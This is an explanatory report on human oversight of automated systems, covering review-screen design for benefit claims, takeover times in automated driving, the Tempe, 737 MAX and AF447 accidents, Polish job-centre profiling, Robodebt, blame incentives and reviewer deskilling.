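Suppose the benefit office starts with a screen that shows "Refuse, 97% confident" at the top, followed by a paragraph of reasons and a banner warning that AI can make mistakes. The payslip is three clicks away. The accept button is already selected, an override requires a written justification, and the next claim appears as soon as the caseworker finishes. In the table below, "well supported" means that several experiments found effects in the same direction, though they may not have tested the change on benefit claims.

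| Before | After | Finding behind the change | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of reasons | No paragraph; a short list of the facts that decide the claim, each linked to its document | Explanations did not beat a confidence score in three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* or significantly help the clinicians of Jacobs and colleagues | Well supported for removing the paragraph, weakly for the list |
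| Payslip three clicks away | Payslip beside the extracted income, with the relevant line highlighted | Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, and written directions did not (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Well supported, but only in the laboratory |
| Recommendation first | Caseworker enters the income before she sees the software's figure | Forcing helped people correct errors (Buçinca and colleagues), but judging first did worse with heart sounds (Neely) | Weakly supported, with conflicting results |
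| Raw confidence of 97% | Score calibrated for this type of claim, plus a note of any missing document | Calibrated scores accompanied better decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, without a comparison group that lacked them | Weakly supported |
| Banner on every claim | Flag only where a second program reads the payslip differently | Case-by-case ratings and a benchmark figure together raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | Weakly supported by one trial |
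| "Accept" preselected; written reason for overrides only | Equal effort to accept or override, and a third button to request evidence | Reasoning about costs, and tutors' complaints about yes-or-no choices (Faas and colleagues) | Weakly supported |
| Next claim appears, with no feedback | Monthly note on which overrides proved right and which faults the provider has fixed | Tutors remained unsure whether their work had any effect (Faas and colleagues) | Weakly supported |

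Entering the income is the most doubtful change and one of the more expensive. If it takes a minute per claim, it adds about 33 hours a month for the 2,000 low-confidence claims. At the earlier price of €10 for a ten-minute review, that is €2,000, which equals the harm from four wrong decisions at €500 each. The step would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate from 60% to a little over 61% and changed nothing else. If it also raised the false override rate from 3% to 4%, caseworkers would override about 17 more correct outputs, and the catch rate would have to reach about 66% for the step to break even.

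## Preparing people to take control from a machine

When a machine acts continuously, the operator must take control while events are still unfolding, often within seconds and after a long spell with nothing to do. A caseworker who doubts a proposed refusal can leave the claim open while she telephones the employer, but a driver whose car stops steering itself on a motorway has to act immediately. Whether the operator can take control successfully depends on how long the takeover lasts and how much notice the machine gives.

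### Time needed and time available

A takeover has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do, acts, and steadies the machine. A person can serve as a fallback only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stabilise) ≤ t(available)

The available time runs from the first sign the operator could use, such as an alarm, to the last moment when the right action would still prevent the harm.

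Suppose the steps take one, three, one, one and two seconds, eight in total. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers 240 metres in that time. Firm braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, so the car would have to warn its driver 315 metres before an obstacle. The long-range radar on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 reached at most 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber drove that car at no more than 20 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the same radar would leave a driver three and a half seconds before braking had to start. A louder alarm would save at most part of the first second, because the driver spends the other seven on the steps after noticing it.

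In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of people taking over from driving automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Many of these experiments gave drivers only a few seconds before a simulated collision, which forces quick responses. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take control at their own pace. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds, but the slowest was almost 26 seconds. When the drivers had been reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds.

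Most studies measure only the time until the driver first brakes, steers or switches the automation off, and not the time the driver then needs to regain steady control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. A driver who takes the wheel in three seconds may therefore still be driving badly half a minute later.

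Slow takeovers matter more to a designer than the average takeover time. If a fleet issues 10,000 takeover requests a month and the driver needs longer than the car allows in 2% of them, then 200 times a month nobody is in control when the time runs out. Halving the average takeover time would not reduce that number if the slowest 2% stayed as slow.

### Out of the loop

People who have only been watching a machine tend to take over badly when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 by giving people an expert system that helped with navigation decisions and then making the system fail. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure and understood the situation less well, though they had noticed the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from working out the answer to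 passively receiving it. Bainbridge had argued much the same about plant operators in 1983.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether the problem grows with the amount of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated. The stages of work ran from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and a system ranked higher if it took over later stages or did more within a stage. They compared this ranking with people's performance using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

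| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved routine performance and worsened performance after a breakdown. The results for workload and situation awareness were weaker and varied between experiments. Six experiments compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also selected the action, and the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that operators cope better with a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But judging by the individual results, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure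 performance after a breakdown. It is a reason to take the difference between the two kinds of system seriously, but a poor estimate of how much harm automating the choice of action does.

Most participants were students, and rankings do not measure the size of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the whole system's behaviour is hard to foresee. A designer can use the meta-analysis to decide which failures to test, but still has to measure how the system's own operators handle them.

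In cars, automation also changes where drivers direct their attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared cars that only keep their distance from the vehicle ahead with cars that also steer. A driver with adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can turn to something else. With either system, drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Later studies disagree about some effects. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found workload worse with partial automation than in manual driving, while others found it similar.

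### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber expected the operator in the driver's seat to intervene in emergencies.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". The software discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for this.

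The software recognised that the car would crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. No alert sounded during that second. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

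Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the two systems conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well. Uber later fixed both problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking commands would take priority.

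The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and she looked there for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent it. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds when the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She could respond to an alarm despite her distraction, but the emergency alarm came too late to be of use.

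The car had an inward-facing camera that could have shown managers the distraction, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, after a tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The remaining operator then had to record those events as well, with nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching the road.

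The design made human error likely because it relied on the operator to brake in an emergency without giving her a timely alarm. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would still have left only 1.2 seconds, too little for most people who are looking away. The better opportunity came earlier, when the software kept changing its classification of what it had detected for more than four seconds. The engineers could have programmed the vehicle to slow down in response to that instability.

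### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that the sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high.

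One MCAS activation could move the tail for more than nine seconds. The pilots could counteract it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still high. The Lion Air crew counteracted it more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset the system's movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

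Boeing had left MCAS out of the description of the aircraft's systems in the pilots' manual. It reasoned that pilots would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. That procedure included switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, but it described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The faulty sensor also caused other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Amid these alarms, the crew had to work out which fault mattered most.

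A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee criticised the assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots in those tests therefore faced an easier problem than the Lion Air crew did.

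The day before the accident, different pilots faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Knowing about MCAS was not always enough, though. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had issued a bulletin about the fault, and they also switched off the electric trim, but by then the forces on the tail were too great for the pilots to move it by hand. After they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

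In this case the decisive choice was to let a single unchecked sensor trigger powerful, repeated commands and to rely on pilots to diagnose the fault within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column. These changes reduce how often pilots must rescue the aircraft and make the rescue easier, whereas training alone would only have made it easier.

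### Air France 447, 2009

On Air France flight 447, control passed to the pilots openly and all at once. The Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, places the loss of reliable speed data at 2:10:05 and the impact at 2:14:28. All 228 people on board died.

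The aircraft responded as its designers intended. Its flight control system rejected the speed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a lower level of control, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In this mode, the aircraft no longer prevented a pilot from stalling it, which means raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots had to fly manually at high altitude, in turbulence and at night, without knowing why the automation had disconnected.

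After the autopilot disconnected on AF447, the pilot at the controls moved his sidestick from side to side almost as far as it would go and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The investigators attributed the size of these movements to startle and emotional shock. *FlightGlobal's David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* adds that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude made the problem worse. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but the crew never recognised the stall.

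The speed displays were wrong for only about a minute. The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had held the nose and the thrust close to where they had been while working out the fault. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but the co-pilots did not connect it with what they saw. The instruments did not show the angle of attack directly, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning sounded again, so the correct action seemed to bring the danger back.

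The aircraft's design made the error likely by returning full manual control abruptly, when the crew had the least reliable information, without identifying the fault or pointing them to the procedure. A crash was not inevitable, since other crews of similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely. But the design required two surprised people to diagnose the fault within seconds.

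### Comparing the remedies

Remedies that reduce the need for the operator to react quickly are usually more dependable than those that make the operator faster or more likely to be ready.

| Remedy | What it improves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Chance that the operator is watching | A person can look at the road without taking it in |
| Staged warnings | Time to notice and understand | Hazards the machine recognises late or not at all |
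| Limits on where the system operates | Time available, and number of takeovers | Unexpected events inside the limits |
| Safe stop without a person | Outcome if nobody responds | Places where stopping is itself dangerous |
| Regular manual practice | Deciding, acting and stabilising | Faults that nobody thought to practise |
| Remote assistance | Help with slow or unusual problems | Emergencies lasting seconds, and many requests at once |

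Monitoring works best if it prompts the operator immediately and someone acts on repeated lapses. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

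Staged warnings begin while a hazard is still uncertain and become more insistent as it develops. They cause more false alarms, which Uber had tried to avoid with its one-second delay. A designer can make those false alarms less disruptive by matching the strength of the response to the certainty of the hazard. The car might slow gently and show a message for a doubtful object ahead, and use a loud alarm and hard braking only when a collision is likely.

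A car that slows down while the driver takes over can stop in a much shorter distance. In the earlier example, the car kept going at 30 metres per second for eight seconds and then needed 75 metres to stop, for a total of 315 metres. If it instead slows by 2 m/s² as soon as the warning sounds, it covers 176 metres in those eight seconds and is down to 14 metres per second. The driver can then stop in another 16 metres, for a total of 192. If the driver never responds, the car can keep slowing until it stops.

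Such a stop requires working brakes and steering and a rough estimate of the machine's position. Stopping in a fast lane can cause another crash, so reaching the hard shoulder is better, though it requires more from the system. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its designers could provide a mode that holds pitch and thrust steady while the pilots identify a fault.

Limits on operation also give people more time to take control. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum of 25 mph, down from 45. At the lower speed, a driver has almost twice as long to react to an object at a given distance, and the car needs less than a third as much room to brake. The software should enforce such limits. Uber's cars could drive themselves only on mapped routes, but the company left operators to judge whether the weather was suitable.

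Manual practice matters most when a machine cannot safely stop, as with an aircraft at cruising altitude. Flying by hand on a calm approach keeps some skills fresh but does not prepare pilots for the autopilot disconnecting without explanation at 35,000 feet. They also need to practise handling the surprise and diagnosing the problem, including when alarms are misleading.

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait, such as a driverless taxi stopped at a blocked road. It cannot replace a safe stop, because the remote person must go through the same five steps with a poorer view and a possible connection delay. Requests can also arrive together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent confirmation requests to remote staff at dark traffic lights, and the company said the surge caused delays. If four people serve 100 cars, each request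 takes 30 seconds and all the cars send one at once, the last request is resolved after 12 and a half minutes.

### Rules for partly automated cars

Engineers classify driving automation in levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3, the driver may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. This difference determines who has to notice a hazard, and therefore which part of the takeover the law must ensure.

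UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways. In a planned handover, the car must keep driving while it signals the driver to take over, escalate the warning within four seconds, and generally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a stopping manoeuvre. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than ten seconds to take over, so the stopping manoeuvre is an essential part of the safeguard.

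UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, give escalating warnings and, if the driver still does not respond, stop. In the European Union, a camera-based distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars in July 2026, whether or not they have automated steering. Above 50 km/h, it must warn drivers who look down for about three and a half seconds.

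In the Tempe crash, the operator looked down about six seconds before impact, so such a warning, issued after three and a half seconds, would have left her about two and a half seconds. The NTSB estimated that she would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. The remaining half a second is hardly enough to look up, recognise a pedestrian and brake, though braking later could still have made the impact less severe. The warning's main benefit would probably have come earlier in the trip, by discouraging her from watching the phone at all.

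American rules rely more on investigation after the fact. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software, a level 2 system despite its name. It cited reports of cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. A driver has to recognise such a manoeuvre as a mistake before correcting it, and the car gives no takeover warning for an error it has not detected.

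A crash in China in March 2025 showed how little time a warning can leave. According to data from the manufacturer, Xiaomi, one of its cars was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance switched on when it warned of an obstacle and began to brake. The driver took control, but within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three people. A driver cannot serve as a fallback if the warning comes too late for an ordinary person to avoid the collision.

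### When a human fallback is not a safeguard

Safety engineers often multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards. If software mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and an operator is assumed to miss one in 100 of those, the calculated rate of harm is one in 100,000 hazards. But an operator who looks away 34% of the time, as the one in Tempe did, would miss about a third of the mishandled hazards even if she responded perfectly whenever she was watching. About one hazard in 2,900 would then lead to harm, which is 34 times the calculated rate.

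Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the operator's is also wrong if the fault that defeats the machine makes the operator's task harder. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off several other cockpit alarms, and the ice that disconnected Flight 447's autopilot also removed the speed readings its pilots needed. An operator's success rate in ordinary takeovers is a poor guide to these cases. The safety analysis needs a separate success rate for them, measured in tests that include the misleading information.

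A deployer should not count on a human takeover in its safety calculations for hazards that leave less time than slow but competent operators need. The same applies if nobody has measured operators' attention over full shifts, or if operators cannot see the evidence that a takeover is necessary. It can still be sensible to keep an operator in the seat, since she may prevent some accidents. But the machine then has to be acceptably safe when she does nothing, through a safe stop or tighter limits on where it runs. If it isn't, the deployer should not put it into service.

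## Giving reviewers time, skill and authority

A caseworker has more time to review a file than a driver has to take over a car, but her employer decides how much. In the benefit office, two reviewers have a combined 240 hours a month. That gives them 7.2 minutes per claim if they review only the 2,000 with low confidence scores, but 1.4 minutes if a manager wants a human signature on all 10,000.

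Having caseworkers sign every file would probably add more errors than it removes. When 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers wrongly change 3% of the correct ones, they must catch more than 57% of the errors to remove more than they add. The office's caseworkers caught 60% when they had ten minutes for each file, and they are unlikely to come close to that in 86 seconds.

### How many minutes a review needs

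Records of past reviews are a poor guide to how long a review should take, because they show how fast people worked while other cases were waiting. The office can instead watch experienced caseworkers review a sample of files with no queue, and note how long each file takes, including telephone calls. Other staff should decide the same files afresh, so that the office also knows whether the extra time helped the reviewers find errors. Different kinds of claim need separate timings. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

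Suppose the office times 50 reviews. Thirty take 6 minutes, fifteen take 12, and five take 28 because the caseworker has to telephone an employer. The median is 6 minutes, but the total workload depends on the mean, which is 10. An office that used the median would expect 2,000 claims to take 200 hours and conclude that two reviewers were enough. The claims would actually take about 333 hours, so the reviewers would have to cut time somewhere, most likely from the telephone calls, which give them the information the software lacks.

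The number of reviewers an office needs is

N·m / [60·H·(1 − r)]

where N is the number of claims a month, m the mean minutes per review, H the hours each reviewer has, and r the share of those hours that the office keeps free for busy weeks, questions to colleagues and practice. With 2,000 claims, ten minutes each, 120 hours per reviewer and 15% kept free, the office needs 3.3 reviewers. To review all 10,000 claims with the same care, it would need more than 16.

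If the office cannot hire anyone, it has to send its two reviewers fewer claims or give them less time for each. Ignoring the reserve, they can do 1,440 ten-minute reviews in 240 hours. At the rates assumed for low-confidence claims (17% wrong outputs, a 60% catch rate and a 3% false override rate), these reviews avoid about 111 errors. Reviewing all 2,000 claims in 7.2 minutes each avoids more if the catch rate stays above about 47% and the false override rate does not rise. Shorter reviews can therefore be better, and the office should measure the catch rate at both speeds before it chooses. This comparison assumes the office drops claims at random. If it drops those where a reviewer has least to add, longer reviews compare more favourably.

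### Authority in Polish job centres

Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. Between 2014 and 2019, staff in Polish job centres had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they rarely did so.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software scored each person using 24 questions. It took the answers to eight from the person's registration, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points for lower "employability", and all women received one point automatically. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. A total above 59 put them in the third, which excluded them from regular programmes such as training and subsidised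 work. The researchers estimate that this restriction may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance without a duty to look for work.

The counsellor could accept or reject the software's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that staff rejected just under 1 in 100 results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later put the rate below 4%. About 30% of unemployed people were in the third profile, so even if every early rejection had moved someone out of it, staff would have helped only about one in thirty people in that profile.

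Staff agreement with the software is not a convincing explanation for the low override rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change it. The state audit office found it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. A tool can be useless even if it misjudges few people, but staff with such a low opinion of this one would probably have rejected more than one result in a hundred if they had felt free to.

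AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that counsellors had little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better screen design would have done little to help counsellors whose managers prohibited overrides. Counsellors also had to justify rejecting a result but not accepting one.

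The recorded rate probably misses some disagreement, because counsellors could change a result by choosing different answers in the questionnaire. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes staff who adjusted profiles to meet unemployed people's expectations, while many others treated the computer's result as final. These informal corrections may have helped some people, but they left no record that the ministry could learn from or anyone could check for favouritism.

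Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on over-reliance focused on the limits of human cognition and neglected the setting in which caseworkers supervise a system. She groups the influences on Polish caseworkers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Policy mattered because caseworkers could not correct some faults. The ministry had adjusted the formula to place about 60% of unemployed people in the second profile, although the law called for help suited to individual needs. Changing one person's profile left the formula in place. Reviewers therefore need a way to challenge rules as well as individual results. In Poland the challenge came from outside the job centres, when the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had set the scope of the data without a proper basis in statute.

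### What employers reward

Reviewers who have time and authority may still use them to serve their employer's goals at the expense of the people affected. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The benefit office could create the same problem by paying a small bonus for each file. If a caseworker earns 50 cents per file and can accept one in a minute, a careful ten-minute review costs her €4.50 in lost bonuses.

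The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether professionals correct a discriminatory system when they have no such targets. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment's return to pay back to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

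Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third with a fair AI and a third with a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

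The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. The generic AI still changed who was successful. Professionals working alone favoured women somewhat, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the bias by nationality did not. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up over many choices.

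The pay in the experiment reflected employers' interests. Professionals earned more for picking better performers but nothing extra for avoiding discrimination. The generic models also predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 91% accuracy against 84.5%, though neither was tested on a separate set of data). More direct evidence comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not express a willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company's interests first.

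Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and the 12 choices were worth only about €4 to €6 to each professional. The participants also could not meet the applicants, so they lacked the kind of private information that helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. But the interviews and Robodebt both suggest that if the benefit office wants caseworkers to prevent wrongful refusals, it has to count this as part of their performance, and managers have to support it when it slows the queue.

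### Accountability and blame

An employer can also make reviewers answer for their decisions. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students using their flight simulator that they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors. So an office that holds reviewers accountable for the number of files they close should not expect them to catch more errors.

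An earlier experiment with 25 professional pilots, led by Mosier and published in 1998, was less encouraging. Telling the pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who felt more accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. It helps if people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves, do not know what answer their audience wants, and expect it to judge how they decided and not just the outcome. People who know their audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and the Polish counsellors knew what their managers wanted.

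Blame can also distort decisions when it is heavier for one kind of mistake. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, A the blame she expects for accepting a wrong output, and O the blame for overriding a correct one. If she wants to minimise blame, she overrides when

p > O / (A + O)

If a reviewer's manager blames her equally for wrong overrides and missed errors, she overrides when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right, which also minimises the total number of mistakes. If the manager blames wrong overrides four times as heavily, she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure the output is wrong, and lets many errors through. If the manager blames missed errors four times as heavily, she overrides once she sees a 20% chance that the output is wrong, and four out of five overrides made at that threshold are wrong.

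Several studies fit the first pattern, in which blame produces deference. Albright's bail judges became more lenient when they could place some of the responsibility on a recommendation. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the physician. Participants judged a written story, so the experiment shows what physicians might reasonably fear but doesn't measure how they behave.

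There is less evidence that fear of blame causes needless overrides. Some bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became stricter with low-risk people after a released defendant committed a violent crime. They may have feared being blamed for the next such crime, or a vivid memory of this one may have made the danger seem greater than it was.

### The colonoscopy study

A reviewer can also become worse at the work itself. This is one possible explanation for a fall in how often doctors working without AI found growths during colonoscopies at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021, and doctors then performed some colonoscopies with it and others without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 procedures without AI from the three months after. The share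 of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. For example, doctors may have searched less thoroughly because they had more patients. The centres contributed 1,382 colonoscopies to the study in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The results with AI also raise doubts that lost skill was the only cause. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier 28.4%. Chance could explain that gap, but if the software helps as intended, the rate should have risen unless patients or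 working conditions had also changed.

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill, so they may instead have changed their habits. Joel Troya and colleagues (2022) tracked doctors' eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos and found that their gaze travelled less when software marked the polyps. Doctors who have learned to wait for the marks might search properly again after a few days without them, but those who have lost the skill would need retraining. A study could distinguish these explanations by following doctors after the AI is switched off, and by randomly assigning centres to start using it at different times.

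Skill loss is partly a staffing problem for employers. Like the plants Bainbridge described, the benefit office relies on people who learned the job before the software took over most of it. To replace them, the office has to set aside time for learning as well as reviewing, even though the time spent learning produces no extra reviews right away.

### Four ways to keep skills up

Unaided practice means deciding some claims without seeing the software's output. If the office sets aside 5% of its 240 monthly review hours and a claim takes 30 minutes to decide from scratch, the two reviewers can decide 24 claims a month this way. The argument for practice is strong, but the evidence mostly shows which skills fade, not how much practice preserves them. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with and without automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was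 rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The closest equivalent to these mental skills in casework is working out an entitlement, so practice should involve that rather than filling in the occasional form by hand.

An office could rotate staff between reviewing the software's outputs and other work, such as interviewing claimants. This could limit boredom and keep reviewers in touch with the facts behind a file. The EDPS discusses rotation as part of a proposal by Johann Laux, but there the purpose is to keep overseers impartial. The argument comes from political theory and does not establish how often an office should rotate staff to preserve their skill.

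Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) tested training on a system's errors in a laboratory study, in which 24 people supervised a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but the training was not enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Still, it is more specific than the 20 hours of general AI training that did not protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from planted errors. The benefit office could build its training from outputs it has already corrected, including the two-month payslips and the outdated income limits.

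Feedback on outcomes also has some experimental support. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for rare targets and gave them short retraining sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. Afterwards, people missed fewer targets when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. The sessions made people more willing to report a target, so an office that copies the method should expect somewhat more false overrides. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's.

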